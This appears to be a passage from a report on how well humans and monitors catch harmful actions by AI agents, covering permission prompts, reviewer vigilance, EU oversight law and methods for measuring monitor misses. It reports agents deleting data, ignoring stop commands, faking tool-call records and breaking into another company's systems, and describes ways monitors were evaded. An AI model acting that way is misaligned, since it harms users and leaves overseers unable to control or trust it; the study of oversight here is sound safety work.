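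Anthropic also didn't publish how often the testers refused harmless commands. Somebody who refused everything would have scored 100%, so a fair comparison needs both error rates. And the company used the study to justify making auto mode the default. Still, the gap is wide. Even if real stakes had tripled the testers' success rate, it would have been 41%, less than half the classifier's.

### Why users reject plans more often than prompts

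Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of plans. Anthropic takes the 3% figure as a sign that many users approve prompts without reading them.

That may be true, but the 3% rejection rate is weak evidence for it. If one command in 10,000 is harmful, as in the earlier example, users reject about 300 commands for every harmful one, so most rejections must have some other reason, such as the user wanting the job done differently. A high approval rate doesn't show that users trust the agent either. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep working.

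Users usually see a plan before the work starts, in ordinary language, while they are still thinking about what they want, whereas an approval prompt interrupts the work and shows a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 of those 105, the actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information. For example, a prompt for "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

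This suggests showing people what an action is for and what it will change, so that they have a basis for disagreeing. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that prompts also show whether the user could recover from the action. Approving plans can't replace later checks. In the refund task, the agent decided to delete the database only after a test had failed, so a plan written at the start would not have mentioned the deletion.

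### What people need in front of them

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the content of a prompt matters. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name is ordinary, so a person can recognise the problem only if they know the original restriction and where the file's contents came from.

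The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four designs. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them harmful.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| Plus the exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Plus the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
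| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

The fourth design showed the consequence in a sentence or two, such as that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It linked that statement to the steps behind it and left the decision to the person. Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. It is uncertain whether organising the facts helped further. After adjustment, the last two designs differed by about eight percentage points, with a plausible range from 20 points better to four points worse. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either design.

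Prompts with better information take longer to read. In an hour, a person could answer about 220 of the short prompts but only about 110 of the ones organised around the consequence. That pace is impractical for reviewing every command a coding agent runs, but practical for a queue of 50 flagged cases. The volunteers were also given correct statements. In practice, a monitor would produce these statements. When Hossain and colleagues tested it, it detected 89% of 120 violations, and a person would have received no warning about the rest.

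### Rare targets, long watches and automation bias

Psychologists studied similar failures long before AI agents existed. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth had volunteers spend two hours watching a pointer that moved one step every second, pressing a key on the rare occasions when it moved two. They missed about 16% of these double steps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each later half hour.

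Rarity makes people miss things even when they have not been watching for long. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rayed luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. People who seldom find anything tend to stop looking sooner and need more evidence before they report a find.

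Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12%. Radiologists resemble trained reviewers more closely than Anthropic's testers do, although reviewing an agent's trajectory means reasoning about text rather than searching an image.

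Frequent false alarms can also make reviewers less careful. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues, 2006) reviewed studies of hospital prescribing software and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of the alerts. As with permission prompts, many of those decisions were right, because the alert didn't matter for that patient. But a doctor who has correctly dismissed 30 alerts may dismiss the next one without reading it.

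People can also trust software too much, which psychologists call automation bias. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) summarises decades of research on it. People make errors of omission when they fail to act because the software raised no alert, and errors of commission when they follow its advice despite contrary evidence. Police in London, for example, judged a face-recognition system's matches correct about three times as often as they were. Training reduces automation bias but does not remove it.

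People also sometimes reject good advice from an algorithm. A reviewer of agents' records could therefore accept a monitor's explanation for a flag without checking it, or dismiss a correct flag because the last twenty were wrong.

### Correct flags that trained reviewers dismissed

Anthropic disclosed a case of the second kind in August 2026. Its monitors had correctly flagged some of the faulty practice tasks described earlier, but human reviewers dismissed the flags as false alarms, so the tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. The company hasn't published how many correct flags the reviewers dismissed, or why. It is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and working with the tasks' owners to make the flags more accurate.

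Wrongly dismissing flags can be harmful. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 practice tasks that were open to cheating. In simulations, the model then tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, though it had not behaved as badly before this training. The training concentrated the model's exposure to such tasks, so the result doesn't measure the damage from a few wrongly dismissed flags.

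Wrong dismissals also make the monitor look less precise than it is. Suppose 30 of 100 flags are correct and reviewers dismiss 10 of those 30 as false alarms. The records will show a precision of 20% when it was really 30%. A manager who trusts the records may then raise the threshold to cut false alarms, which will cause the monitor to miss more harm.

The reviewers in this case judged training tasks, not agents' actions. No published study appears to have measured how often trained reviewers judge agents' flagged actions correctly. Anthropic has reported that its staff read about 50 high-priority cases each week, but it hasn't published how often they judge them correctly. Outside researchers can't easily measure this because they would need both the records and a reliable way to establish what happened.

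*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence from 36 programmers who checked code written by an agent. Some of the code contained a fault that the automatic checks didn't catch. The programmers had been told these checks covered only basic functions, and had time to read the code and run their own tests. They fixed the fault in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 79% of the failures, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at four or five out of five.

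Self-rated experts fixed 57% of the faults and beginners fixed 17%, but people who often used AI agents did no better than others. The programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the fault and 5.8 minutes on the others, though some of the extra time may have gone into fixing the fault after they found it. Nobody had flagged the code, whereas people reviewing a queue of flagged actions would start with a reason for suspicion. Even so, a reviewer's confidence seems to be a poor guide to whether the decision is right, so an organisation shouldn't use it to decide which cases need a second look.

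### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Sending reviewers fewer and better flags saves time and should also make them more accurate, because real cases make up more of the queue. In the earlier example of a million daily actions, a monitor with a tenth of the false alarms produced 480 flags instead of 4,080, with 83 real cases in either queue. Wolfe's volunteers missed 30% of tools when they appeared in 1% of pictures and 16% when they appeared in 10%. If reviewers missed real cases at those rates, they would catch 58 in the long queue and 70 in the short one. Those miss rates come from looking at pictures, so only the direction of the effect is likely to carry over.

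One experiment with agents found no such benefit. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day, in sessions that averaged about 11 minutes. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who reviewed all 18 actions approved 40% of these excessive ones. For a second group, a model let eight harmless actions through and left the other ten for people to review, including all seven excessive ones. This group approved 46% of the excessive actions.

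A third group wrote a rule in advance for each of four kinds of action, choosing whether the assistant could always do it, had to ask, or could never do it. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant asked about an excessive action, they approved it 67% of the time. This shows that a company can't count on people to judge better just because they get fewer questions. It doesn't show that rules make people careless, because Yan added participants to this group after the random assignment had ended, and some may simply have wanted a lounge pass. Excessive actions were common in all three groups, so rarity had little chance to affect people's judgment.

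A more promising approach is to ask reviewers for their own judgment before they see the software's assessment. Green cites experiments in which people worked better with an algorithm if they made a preliminary decision without it. This is harder to arrange in a queue of flags, because reviewers already know that the monitor flagged each case. An organisation could hide the score and the monitor's explanation until the reviewer has recorded a first decision, and mix in some cases that the monitor didn't flag. Each case would take longer to review, and nobody seems to have tested the method on agents' records.

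Planted cases, which the next section treats as a way to measure misses, may also keep reviewers alert, but perhaps not for long. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers caught 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had failed visibly, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and overall the programmers did no better after a visible failure than before one. In the mammogram study, the planted cancers were added too slowly to change how rare cancer was, and the radiologists still missed 30% of them. To keep reviewers alert, an organisation would probably have to plant cases often, which takes reviewing time, and tell reviewers promptly when they miss one.

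Rotating reviewers addresses tiredness. When Mackworth let people alternate half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, their performance no longer declined. Turan's simulated reviewer got worse with each case, but no one has measured whether people who review agents' records do too. In Anthropic's study, even fresh testers blocked only 17% of dangerous commands, so perfect rotation would still have let most of those commands through. Rotation would probably help more in a team that reads hundreds of flags a day than in one that reads 50 a week.

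A second reviewer can help if the two make different mistakes. If each independently misses 30% of real cases, both will miss only 9%. *Computer Aids and Human Second Reading as Interventions in Screening Mammography*, a 2008 review by Paul Taylor and Henry Potts, offers some support from breast screening. It found that two readers, with a procedure for settling disagreements, detected more cancers than one and called back fewer women for further tests.

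Reviewers often find the same cases hard. In Anthropic's study, the testers caught 15% of the dangerous commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 missed commands instead of six. A second reviewer should not know the first one's decision, since they may otherwise just confirm it.

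A reviewer's correct decision doesn't help if the agent ignores it. Jarmak warns that a review can record a rejection without blocking the action. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* had refused several requests, but the agent tried another approach, and the person could no longer tell whether it respected the limit. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to.

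SiliconANGLE's *Why ‘human in the loop’ falls short* (2026), an opinion piece by analyst Jason Bloomberg, lists a common proposal to borrow a factory rule that lets any worker who notices a defect stop the production line. Bloomberg thinks this and similar measures may be necessary but won't be enough, partly because businesses want their automated work to go faster. For agents, the rule would mean giving every reviewer a control that halts the agent's software directly, without relying on the agent to obey a message. Such a control doesn't make reviewers better at spotting harm, but it raises the chance that a review prevents it (r in the earlier formula).

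### What European law asks of human overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, education and credit scoring. The European Commission has estimated that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market fall into this class. It probably includes an agent that ranks job applicants, but not the online shop's coding agent.

Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for problems, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces, two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

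Under the EU AI Act, the provider must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They point out that the duty falls on the provider, who controls the design and instructions, while many causes of the bias, such as workload, arise in the organisation that uses the system. Article 26 requires that organisation to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the organisation should also have to address the bias, as far as it controls the causes.

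These duties don't apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. The regulation entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm Cobalt. According to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, the rules apply from December 2, 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery.

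Enforcement will be difficult because awareness is a state of mind, and one bad decision rarely proves that a reviewer relied too heavily on software. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could instead examine the conditions of the review, including when reviewers recorded their decisions. For example, a reviewer who closed 40 long cases at eight seconds each can't have read them. A provider might also try to meet the duty with a notice warning people about automation bias, even though research suggests that explicit instructions don't eliminate it.

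### Can a duty to oversee protect a bad system?

Green objects to such duties more fundamentally. He examined 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms, and concluded that most evidence contradicts their assumption that people can oversee algorithms reliably. Requiring oversight anyway can make matters worse by reassuring the public about a flawed system and letting an agency adopt it. It also shifts blame to the system's users. After police in Detroit arrested a man because of a wrong face match, the police chief and the technology companies blamed the people who had used the system, although the chief and the companies had chosen to introduce it.

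The same could happen with agents. A company might give an error-prone agent access to its live database because a person approves every command. If the findings of Anthropic's study hold there, that person would approve most of the dangerous commands and would then be the obvious person to blame for the damage.

Green proposes that an agency justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and then obtain public approval before adopting it. He says that if a system is too unreliable to use without constant human correction, the agency should improve it or stop using it. He doesn't want to leave the decisions to software instead of people.

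One reply is that overseeing an agent can be easier than the tasks Green considered. A judge can't check a prediction that a defendant will commit another crime, but a reviewer can open a backup to find out whether the deleted orders were real, and can sometimes restore them. This reply doesn't apply to some flagged actions, such as a large code change with a subtle fault.

Laux and Ruschemeier offer another reply, based on their reading of Article 14. They argue that because the article requires effective oversight, a provider has to do more than put a person in the process and issue a warning. They want the Act's forthcoming technical standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI, and they describe testing each oversight arrangement by experiment as a possible "gold standard". Such tests would answer much of Green's objection, since he also asks for evidence that oversight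 works. But Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that lawmakers will require such costly tests for every high-risk system. Without the tests, a company could still formally comply while using reviewers who catch very little.

Anthropic's study of permission prompts is a test of this kind, and the company replaced most prompts with a classifier in response to the result. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. People may well be more careful with these changes, because they are rarer and users have more to lose, but the study didn't test that.

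## How can an organisation find out what its flags miss?

A reviewer catches a harmful action only if it gets through four stages. The monitor has to examine the action and flag it, later filters have to keep the flag, and the reviewer has to recognise the harm. Multiplying the share that gets through each stage gives the overall chance of catching harm:

**chance of a catch = coverage × detection × survival × recognition**

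Coverage here means the share of harmful actions that the monitor examines. Each later share applies only to the actions that passed the previous stage. Suppose a company's agents take 1,000 harmful actions in a year.

| Stage | Share that gets through | Harmful actions left |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor examines the action | 25% | 250 |
| The monitor flags it | 80% | 200 |
| Later filters keep the flag | 90% | 180 |
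| The reviewer recognises the harm | 70% | 126 |

Reviewers catch about 13% of the harm, although the company could truthfully report that its monitor flags 80% of the harmful actions it examines. Doubling coverage would raise the share caught to 25%, compared with only 16% for a perfect monitor at the current coverage.

To measure how much each stage catches, an organisation has to use the cases that actually reach that stage. Reviewers who recognise 95% of blatant examples in a training exercise may do much worse on a queue of subtle ones.

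Anthropic has had known failures at all four stages. The subagents that deleted jobs on its cluster ran outside its monitoring, its newer monitors missed the malicious package when Anthropic replayed the records, and human reviewers dismissed correct flags on training tasks. In two other incidents, Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs from a computing cluster, and a better monitor would not have helped because the filters failed. Anthropic reported in April that its monitor had flagged both incidents, but neither flag got through the later stages to a reviewer, probably because the second stage concentrates on the most dangerous kinds of misbehaviour.

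### Reading cases that nobody flagged

The most direct way to look for misses is to read a random sample of unflagged cases. Suppose reviewers read 3,000 and find nothing harmful. If a share p of the unflagged cases were harmful, the chance of such a clean sample would be:

**(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰**

The chance that the sample contains no harmful case falls to 5% when the rate of harmful cases, p, is about 0.1%. Statisticians call 0.1% the 95% upper bound, because at any higher rate the sample would have contained a harmful case more than 95% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of cases read gives nearly the same bound.

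A rate of 0.1% still allows 1,000 missed cases in a million. In the earlier example of a million daily actions, the monitor missed only 17 of the 100 harmful ones. Reviewers would have to read about 59,000 unflagged actions to expect to find one of the 17. To bring the upper bound down to one in 59,000, they would have to read about 176,000 without finding any, which would take more than 14,000 hours at five minutes each. Random review can therefore reveal that a monitor is missing many harmful actions, but it can't confirm that a good monitor misses as few as it seems to.

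The bound also assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful case they read. If they recognise only 70% of them, the bound rises to 0.14%, or about 1,400 cases in a million. People tend to miss a larger share of harmful cases when such cases are rare, and they are rarer among unflagged cases than among flagged ones.

The company needs to sample discarded flags and unexamined activity as well as low-scoring cases. Discarded flags are a good place to start because there are few of them and the monitor has already flagged them as suspicious. If the company read 20 a week for a year and found none harmful, the upper bound on the share of harmful cases in that group would fall to about 0.3%.

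Anthropic has done some review of this kind on the software that scores its models in training and testing. Researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts, a substantial minority of which they chose at random, by searching for particular text, or by other methods that don't depend on a model's scores. They found few important misses. Outsiders can't calculate a bound on the miss rate without knowing how many transcripts the researchers chose at random.

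Random review also depends on accurate records. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, after OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. The agents had also learned to fake the record of their tool calls, which affected about 7% of the transcripts the investigators reviewed. A reviewer who drew one of these transcripts at random would have read a false account of what the agent did.

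### Separate samples for rare classes

A random sample of all activity that contains no harmful actions reveals little about a rare type of action. If payments make up 0.5% of what a company's agents do, a random sample of 3,000 actions will contain about 15 of them. If all 15 are harmless, the upper bound on the share of payments that are harmful is still 18%. In a million actions, 900 of the 5,000 payments could therefore be harmful without contradicting the sample.

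The company can fix this by sampling payments separately. If reviewers read 300 payments and found nothing wrong, the upper bound on the share of payments with a problem would fall to 1%. The company would need a random sample of about 60,000 actions to get that many payments.

The company then has to weight the results by each class's share of activity. Suppose a million actions include 5,000 payments, and reviewers read 300 payments and 2,700 other actions. They find three harmful payments and nothing else. One per cent of the sampled payments were harmful, so the best estimate is 50 harmful actions in the million. Pooling the samples would inflate that estimate to 1,000, or 3 in every 3,000, because the company deliberately oversampled payments. The other 995,000 actions could still contain up to about 1,100 harmful ones, because the sample of 2,700 is too small to rule that out.

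Small numbers cause the same problem when a company tests the monitor itself. Jarmak gives the example of a 100-item test set in which defects occur at their natural frequency. The set might contain only two defects, so missing one would change the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points.

### Testing just below the line

Banks check a threshold with a method that takes less work, called below-the-line testing. Analysts review cases that fell just short of producing an alert as though they had produced one. A bank whose rule flags three cash deposits of $8,000 to $10,000 within a week could run a second version that starts at $7,000 and collect the accounts that match only the looser rule.

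Suppose analysts review 200 of those accounts and find that 12, or 6%, are suspicious, compared with 8% of the accounts above the line. The reviewed accounts are then almost as likely to be suspicious as those above the line, so the bank should probably lower it. If the analysts find none, the upper bound on the share of suspicious accounts is 1.5%.

The online shop's monitor has a threshold of 70, so the shop could do the same by reviewing 200 actions that scored between 60 and 69. This band would include the deletion that scored 65 in an earlier example. If the shop found no harm in the 200 actions, the chance of harm per action could still be about 1.5%. If a review costs $5 and prevents harm half the time, an action with that chance of harm is worth reviewing whenever the harm would cost more than about $670. The result would therefore justify keeping the threshold only for smaller losses.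 For a $50,000 loss, the shop would need to find no harm in about 15,000 actions before it could say that the band wasn't worth reviewing.

Below-the-line testing finds only harmful actions that scored just under the threshold for flagging. If the monitor doesn't recognise a type of harm and scores it 5, a test of the band from 60 to 69 won't include it. At Merrill Lynch, a test that raised the limit between matching trades from ten seconds to 15 would not have caught anyone who waited a minute. Activity the system doesn't monitor, such as most of TD Bank's transactions, has no score, so this kind of test can't find it.

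An organisation can widen its search for missed cases by sampling actions from every score band, heavily near the flagging threshold and lightly at the bottom. Reviewers shouldn't know which band a case came from, since they may look less carefully if they know it had a low score.

### Planting harmful cases

An organisation can plant test cases instead of waiting for rare harm to occur, and it knows the right answer to each in advance. To test a monitor, it writes synthetic transcripts in which an agent does something harmful, mixes them with ordinary ones, and counts how many of the harmful ones the monitor flags.

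The result depends heavily on the kind of cases planted. The table shows the April update's figures for how often the Anthropic monitor that reads both prompts and completions caught harm in several tests. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads.

| Test cases | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 100% |
| Attacks written by a model | 14 of 15 |
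| A set of 20 hard transcripts | 87% |
| The same set, with 200,000 tokens of harmless activity first | 63% |
| Real transcripts of reckless or risky behaviour inside Anthropic | 5 of 7 |
| The best strategy that METR's tester found | About 0% |

Anyone who wanted a flattering figure could choose the first row. The mixture of planted cases also affects the result. If 80 of 100 planted cases resembled the synthetic transcripts and 20 resembled the hard ones preceded by harmless activity, the monitor would catch about 93. With the proportions reversed, it would catch about 70.

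The seven real transcripts most closely resemble the cases the monitor is meant to catch, but with so few, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 96%. An earlier version of the monitor, which didn't reason step by step before deciding, caught six of the seven but did worse on most of the other tests. The last row matters mainly if an agent knows the strategy. Anthropic's best guess is that Mythos Preview couldn't reliably exploit such weaknesses.

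A fixed set of planted cases also can't show what happens when somebody adapts to the monitor. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic's training monitors reliably detected about 90% of the known ways of cheating for a reward that Anthropic tested. Anthropic then had a model repeatedly rewrite the detected cheats, with access to the monitor's reasoning between attempts. About 40% of the cheats tested fell below the severity threshold. Anthropic considers this test unrealistically hard, and notes that it doesn't train its models against this monitoring.

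A test case checks only the stages after the point where the organisation inserts it. METR's tester, working inside the live system, found that changing one setting on an agent's computer made Anthropic's software misidentify where the agent's traffic came from, which greatly reduced the chance of monitoring. The tester also found a bug that left subagents' calls unmonitored. A synthetic transcript fed directly to the monitor would have skipped both faulty steps and given a perfect result.

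METR (2026) judged that none of the weaknesses it found severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's risk report on an earlier model. The exercise also gave Anthropic agent transcripts containing covert attacks, which it can use to test later monitors. Such transcripts become less informative once developers have adjusted a monitor to catch them, so a company should keep some in reserve.

### Planting cases in the reviewers' queue

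Airports use planted cases to test baggage screeners. In threat image projection, software inserts a stored picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. If the screener stops the bag, the software displays a message that the threat was artificial. If the screener lets it through, the software records a miss and notifies the screener. Over thousands of bags, the airport measures each screener's detection rate during ordinary work.

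That rate applies only to the pictures in the library. Screeners who see the same pictures repeatedly, or learn that inserted objects have slightly unnatural edges, will score higher than they would against real weapons. The library also can't contain a kind of bomb that nobody has thought of.

A company could plant one synthetic trajectory a week in a queue of 50 flagged cases. If reviewers escalated 35 of the first 50 planted cases, their recognition rate would be 70%, with a plausible range of 55% to 82%, which is fairly wide for a year's work. Planting more cases would narrow the range sooner, but it would take reviewers' time from real cases and make harm seem more common than it is, which could improve their performance.

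A planted test case has to look real even when a reviewer checks its details. A reviewer who looks up the employee responsible for the agent and finds no such person will know the case is a test. Someone outside the review team also has to know which cases are planted, so that nobody suspends a real employee's access over an invented leak.

### Comparing two independent channels

Some harm comes to light without the monitor. An employee notices missing files, a customer complains, or another company reports an attack. By comparing these cases with the monitor's, an organisation can estimate how many cases neither found:

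**total ≈ found by the monitor × found by staff ÷ found by both**

Suppose the monitor finds 40 harmful cases and staff independently report 10, of which the monitor also found 8. This suggests that the monitor catches 80% of harmful cases, so its 40 would be 80% of a total of 50 (40 × 10 ÷ 8). The two lists contain 42 different cases, so about 8 would remain undiscovered. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake, by marking some, releasing them, and checking how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

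The estimate is rough when the numbers are small. With only ten staff reports, the monitor's true catch rate could plausibly be from 44% to 97%, which gives a total between 42 and about 90.

The method's main weakness is that both channels may catch only obvious cases, and a larger sample would not fix this. Suppose there were really 200 harmful cases, 50 obvious and 150 subtle. The monitor finds 40 of the obvious cases, staff find 10, and neither finds any subtle ones. The overlap is still 8 and the estimate is still 50, which equals the number of obvious cases but is only a quarter of the true total. The estimate will also be too low if staff learn of cases from the monitor's flags, because this inflates the overlap.

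OpenAI has published a figure with this weakness, according to *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a 2026 paper by Jørgensen and Homewood for the AI policy research organisation GovAI. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. In the example, if the monitor had also flagged all ten cases that staff reported, the estimate would be 40 cases and no misses. GovAI objects that OpenAI's result means little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour.

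The comparison would be more useful if the second channel worked differently from the monitor. A language model and an employee reading the same transcript are both likely to miss harm that looks ordinary there, but a check of backups, bills or network traffic can reveal it.

### What GovAI asks developers to publish

GovAI concluded that outsiders couldn't judge how effective offline monitoring is overall at either Anthropic or OpenAI, the only two developers it knew to have published anything about theirs. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but a later filter may discard those flags, and GovAI found no figure for how many attacks reach a reviewer.

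The paper makes five recommendations to developers:

1. Publish the share of model outputs that they monitor in each type of deployment.
2. Publish the share of synthetic attacks that reach human reviewers.
3. Publish the share of those attacks that the reviewers escalate.
4. Publish the time between an attack and its detection.
5. Make synthetic attacks similar to the ones a misaligned model might really carry out.

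An outsider who knew the shares monitored, sent to review and escalated could assess the whole detection chain. The recommendation about realism matters because synthetic attacks that are too easy to detect would inflate the shares sent to review and escalated.

As of early December 2026, no developer appears to have published all of these figures. Anthropic discloses sampling rates for several kinds of internal traffic, but not how much traffic each kind contains, so outsiders can't calculate the overall share sampled. OpenAI has reported that monitoring misses less than 0.1% of its traffic, according to Charnock and colleagues. But high coverage of one kind of activity can leave gaps in others. For example, the monitors that read agents' reasoning weren't running on the security tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring requirements to tests and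 training in which sufficiently capable models use tools.

Anthropic's April update gives the closest figure for the share of attacks that reach reviewers. The company inserted five transcripts from an internal exercise into a day's traffic, and its second stage let four of them through. The test was demanding because that stage discards 95% of the flags it receives. But with only five cases, the true share of attacks it lets through could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 99%. Anthropic tested the filters for only one of its two monitors, and said it regularly changed its filters without checking whether the changes made them discard more real harm. It gave no catch rates when it announced its wider offline monitoring in August.

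Neither company appears to have published the share of planted attacks that its reviewers escalate. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic has acknowledged that it hasn't extensively evaluated human review or the step that summarises transcripts for reviewers.

Detection times are available only for individual incidents. Anthropic dates the earliest of the three break-ins it first disclosed to April 2026, and it began the transcript review that found them on July 23. In a letter, the office of US Representative Casar noted that the review began two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and argued that nothing in Anthropic's account suggests the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The fourth break-in, from January, was discovered only because Anthropic was gathering records to share with METR in August.

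An average of detection delays would be misleading, because it leaves out harm that nobody has found yet. Planted cases avoid this problem, since the company knows when each one began and can count those still undetected after a month.

Charnock and colleagues propose that independent evaluators work inside developers, with access similar to an employee's, and publish detailed reports at least quarterly. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting such evaluators. METR spent three weeks at Anthropic and tested the monitoring's coverage and accuracy, but does not report testing what happens after an action is flagged. Testing that too would take longer, and outside investigations can already be expensive. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days on site at OpenAI but stayed for six, and running the AI models that helped them analyse the records cost about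 $400,000.
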